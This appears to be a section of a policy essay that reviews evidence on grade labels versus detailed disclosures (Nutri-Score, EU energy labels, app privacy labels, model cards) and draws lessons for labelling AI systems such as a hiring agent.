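Researchers have tested grades against detailed figures most thoroughly on food. Nutri-Score, which France introduced in 2017, is a coloured letter from A to E on the front of the packet. As *A 20-Country Comparative Assessment of the Effectiveness of Nutri-Score vs. NutrInform Battery* explains, an algorithm calculates the letter from seven properties of 100 grams of the food: energy, saturated fat, sugar, sodium, fibre, protein, and share of fruit, vegetables and nuts. A shopper choosing among ten cereals can therefore compare ten letters instead of 70 numbers, and doesn't have to decide how much fibre makes up for how much sugar.

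This is probably why the grade does so well in tests of quick comparison. In a Belgian experiment, *Consumers' food choices, understanding and perceptions*, people ranked foods by nutritional quality more accurately with Nutri-Score than with a label that lists amounts as a share of a daily guideline. But what people chose did not differ significantly between labels. The paper also describes a French trial in which about 12,000 people shopped in a simulated online supermarket with one of four labels or none. In that trial, Nutri-Score improved choices, and its users filled the healthiest baskets.

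Nutrition labels have less effect in real shops than in laboratory studies. The French health ministry commissioned a 10-week trial in 60 supermarkets, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Researchers put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products and analysed almost 1.7 million purchases. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* reports that Nutri-Score, the best of the four labels tested, raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14% but had no effect on purchases of the rest. On average, the labels' effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

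Taken at face value, this means shoppers added healthy food without giving up the unhealthy kind. A shop that sold 100 items from each third of the range would, with the labels, sell 114 from the healthiest third and still sell 100 from each of the others. A small fall in the other two groups could have gone undetected, but a trial with 484 people in a university cafeteria found something similar. According to *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System*, a critical review, people who received information about Nutri-Score were 10% more likely to buy a healthier item. They also spent more, bought more calories and bought no less of the unhealthy food. The review found only three randomised trials of Nutri-Score that had measured actual purchases. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, a more favourable review, also describes the improvement in what people buy as modest.

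### Why A+++ worked worse than A

The EU's energy label began with classes from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A. From 2014, manufacturers could not sell new refrigerators rated below A+, so a buyer could easily mistake an A+ for a top mark when it was the worst on sale. *European Union Re-scales Energy Label*, by the appliance-efficiency organization CLASP, found that "A+++" motivated consumers less than a plain "A" had. On 1 March 2021, the EU began to return to a scale from A to G (European Commission, 2021).

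*Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) tested the rescaled label with 1,099 German households before the EU introduced it. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary refrigerators that differed in price, size, warranty, customer ratings and energy class. A random third saw the old label, a third saw the new one and a third saw both.

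| Old class | New class in the experiment |
|---|---|
| A+++ | B |
| A++ | E |
| A+ | G |

People who saw only the new label valued the most efficient refrigerators significantly more than people who saw only the old one. The new label rated the same three products from B to G, so the differences looked as large as they were. But people who saw both labels valued the most efficient refrigerators no more than those who saw only the old one, so Faure and colleagues advised governments to keep the changeover short.

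These purchases were imaginary. Refrigerators actually sold in France, Poland, Germany and Belgium used about 3% to 7% less energy in the period up to the end of 2022, but economists can't attribute the fall to the new label. *How effective is the European Union energy label?* tested the old label in a randomised experiment with real stakes. Demand for efficient products was no higher with the label than with no energy information. Telling people a product's lifetime cost made them willing to pay considerably more for efficiency.

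So a number can work better than a letter if it is in a unit the buyer already cares about. Kilowatt-hours are accurate, but few shoppers can convert them into money. In the UK government's experiment, adding running costs to the label increased choices of efficient products by 5% to 14%. A questionnaire for the hiring agent could likewise report "rejects 70 of every 100 applicants without a person looking" instead of a technical measure of accuracy.

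### What people read into a label

A grade can make a poor product look better than a warning would. In *Warning and green labels versus Nutri-Score*, a study of Germans and Israelis, people rated foods of poor nutritional quality as healthier when they had a Nutri-Score than when they had a red warning of the kind Israel uses. Participants from both countries also preferred the Israeli labels. *Front-of-pack labeling and perceived nutritional quality* likewise found that warnings corrected people's mistakes better than Nutri-Score, which might reinforce the healthy image of certain products. Its participants were mostly young, educated women interested in nutrition.

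People also learn little from middle grades. *A randomized controlled trial to test the effects of displaying the Nutri-Score* (Courbet, Jacquemier and colleagues, 2024) found that putting the grade in advertisements strengthened people's opinions of good and bad foods but hardly changed their opinions of foods graded C. An AI scheme that placed most products in a middle level would probably have the same weakness.

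Detailed figures don't prevent such errors. In *Category bias and front-of-package labelling*, people given identical nutrition figures judged the food healthier when they thought it was granola than when they thought it was crisps. They also judged the same amount of salt or fat to be higher in the crisps. A reader who trusts medical software more than a chatbot might see the same error rate as low for the software and alarming for the chatbot.

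### Longer answers

In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace argue that model cards are largely unreadable for people without technical training. They quote the card for Meta's Llama 3.1, which describes an "auto-regressive language model" with an "optimized transformer architecture", and offer a plain-language rewrite. They didn't test either version on readers. The rewrite also shows the risks of simplifying, since it omits the amount of training data and adds that no human monitored the training process, a claim that doesn't appear in the quoted passages of Meta's card.

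One of the few user studies is *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), by Anamaria Crisan and colleagues, who interviewed 30 people. Some were experts, and others were analysts who used language models at work without formal training in machine learning. The study found that the analysts needed more guidance than a standard card gives, and that trying the model on their own examples helped them make sense of it. It recorded people's opinions and their reasoning aloud, so it doesn't show whether anybody made a better decision. The analysts also knew much more than a typical job applicant would.

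App privacy labels are a closer precedent for public disclosure. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a standard form about the data their apps collect, and it shows the answers in the App Store. For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 ordinary iPhone users. Many found the structure confusing and some of the terms unfamiliar, and they couldn't see how the label related to the privacy settings on their phones.

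Some of the answers were also false. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Simon Koch and colleagues recorded what 1,687 apps sent over the internet. At least 276 of them, or 16%, transmitted data that their labels didn't declare, so even a reader who understood the labels perfectly would have been misinformed about those apps. The researchers opened each app without using it, so the true share could be higher.

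### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure laws fail so often that lawmakers should mostly stop writing them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they point out that such a law works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies supply it properly, and people then read it, understand it and use it well. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the law would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

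They also argue that lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, while a consumer faces all of them together. Reading one privacy notice is reasonable, but reading every notice, contract and warning would leave time for little else. They doubt that simpler forms would solve the problem, because the subjects are complicated and a short form must omit things that matter. They think people facing an unfamiliar choice generally want advice rather than data.

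Much of the evidence above supports them. Shoppers ignored energy labels, and drivers believed that a car would react to a construction worker just after reading that it would not.

Defenders of disclosure reply that its main readers are journalists, researchers, lawyers and professional buyers, who can read the long version and advise or protect everyone else. As described earlier, immigration lawyers did this with one of Canada's published assessments, and researchers did it with New York's bias audits.

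An expert who reads an agent's published answers can also help people who never read them. If one in 1,000 of the hiring agent's 40,000 yearly applicants read its answers, it would have 40 readers a year. Just one employment lawyer among them could bring a case that changes the agent for everybody. The 40 would achieve almost nothing if each could only decide whether to apply.

The defence is weaker where experts have no reason to evaluate a product or don't know enough to do it well. Magazines test refrigerators because millions of people buy them, but perhaps no one will review a hiring tool with 50 customers. The people who explain products to users may also know less than one would hope. McDonald and colleagues describe a study in which researchers posing as car buyers visited 18 dealerships. Only six salespeople explained the safety technology thoroughly, and two gave wrong information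 that could have endangered a driver.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that a law shouldn't depend on the public reading a questionnaire. Their argument applies to questionnaires meant to protect consumers directly. It applies much less to those written for regulators, courts and specialists, who need complete answers in a standard format more than they need short ones.

### A grade on top and answers beneath

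A layered label is meant to serve both kinds of reader, with a grade or a few words on the front and the full answers behind a link. The EU's new energy label, for example, has a code that links to a public product database.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), by Aleecia McDonald and colleagues, tested how well 749 internet users could answer questions about companies' privacy policies. Some saw an ordinary policy, while others saw a layered one with a standard summary on top. People with the layered version answered faster but less accurately. No format let people understand the companies' practices reliably. A likely reason for the layered version's lower accuracy is that readers stopped at the summary, even when the answer was in the full policy.

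Layered disclosures work better when the top layer contains the fact the reader needs. Faure and colleagues cite a German study in which adding yearly running costs to the EU energy label led people to choose more efficient refrigerators. Drivers in Czupi and Shi's study likewise did better with a descriptive name and a sentence about their job. In both cases, people could see the short extra information when making their decision, without following a link.

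For the hiring agent, the top layer might read: "High-risk. Rejects 70% of applicants without human review. Rejects people over 55 more often than recruiters did." The results on food warnings suggest that the last two sentences would do more to correct an employer's impression than the "high-risk" class would. The agent's maker would prefer to show other answers, so the regulator should decide which ones go in the top layer.

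### From refrigerators to AI agents

Some of these findings probably apply to AI. People rely on names and first impressions when they can't inspect a product, and AI products are harder to inspect than cars. Effects that look large in an online experiment will probably shrink when people are busy, as they did in French supermarkets. A scale also loses its meaning when most products reach the top. This took many years with the energy label but could happen much faster in AI.

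Frequent rescaling would create a new difficulty. If an AI scheme revised its grades every year and showed the old and new ones together for three months, readers would see both for a quarter of each year, and Faure and colleagues found no benefit from the new label in that situation.

Other findings apply poorly to AI labels. A refrigerator uses about as much electricity in its second month as in its first, so a buyer can rely on the label for years. The hiring agent can change with every model update or new cut-off score, so its label should show which version the developer tested, when, and in what setting. The food and appliance studies don't show whether ordinary readers would notice that such a label was out of date. The car studies are more relevant, since a driver has to know which mode the car is in now. In the IIHS's study of dashboard displays, most people without training struggled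 to tell when lane centring was inactive, and even after training many couldn't explain why it was inactive.

Nutri-Score and the energy label summarize qualities about which most buyers have the same preferences. But a general-purpose AI model may be excellent at drafting letters and dangerous as a source of medical advice, so one grade for both uses would mislead some users. Grades are more defensible for a single kind of use, such as ranking job applicants, if every developer runs the same test.

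The largest difference is that people often don't choose the AI systems that affect them. A job applicant can't switch to different software the way a shopper can switch to different biscuits. For the applicant, acting on a label means asking for a human review or challenging a rejection, and the studies of food and appliances didn't measure anything like that. Before settling on a format, a regulator could test this by giving random groups of applicants the class alone, the eight answers, or a short warning with the answers beneath. It could then check what the applicants believe about the agent and count how many of those the agent wrongly rejected ask a recruiter to look again.
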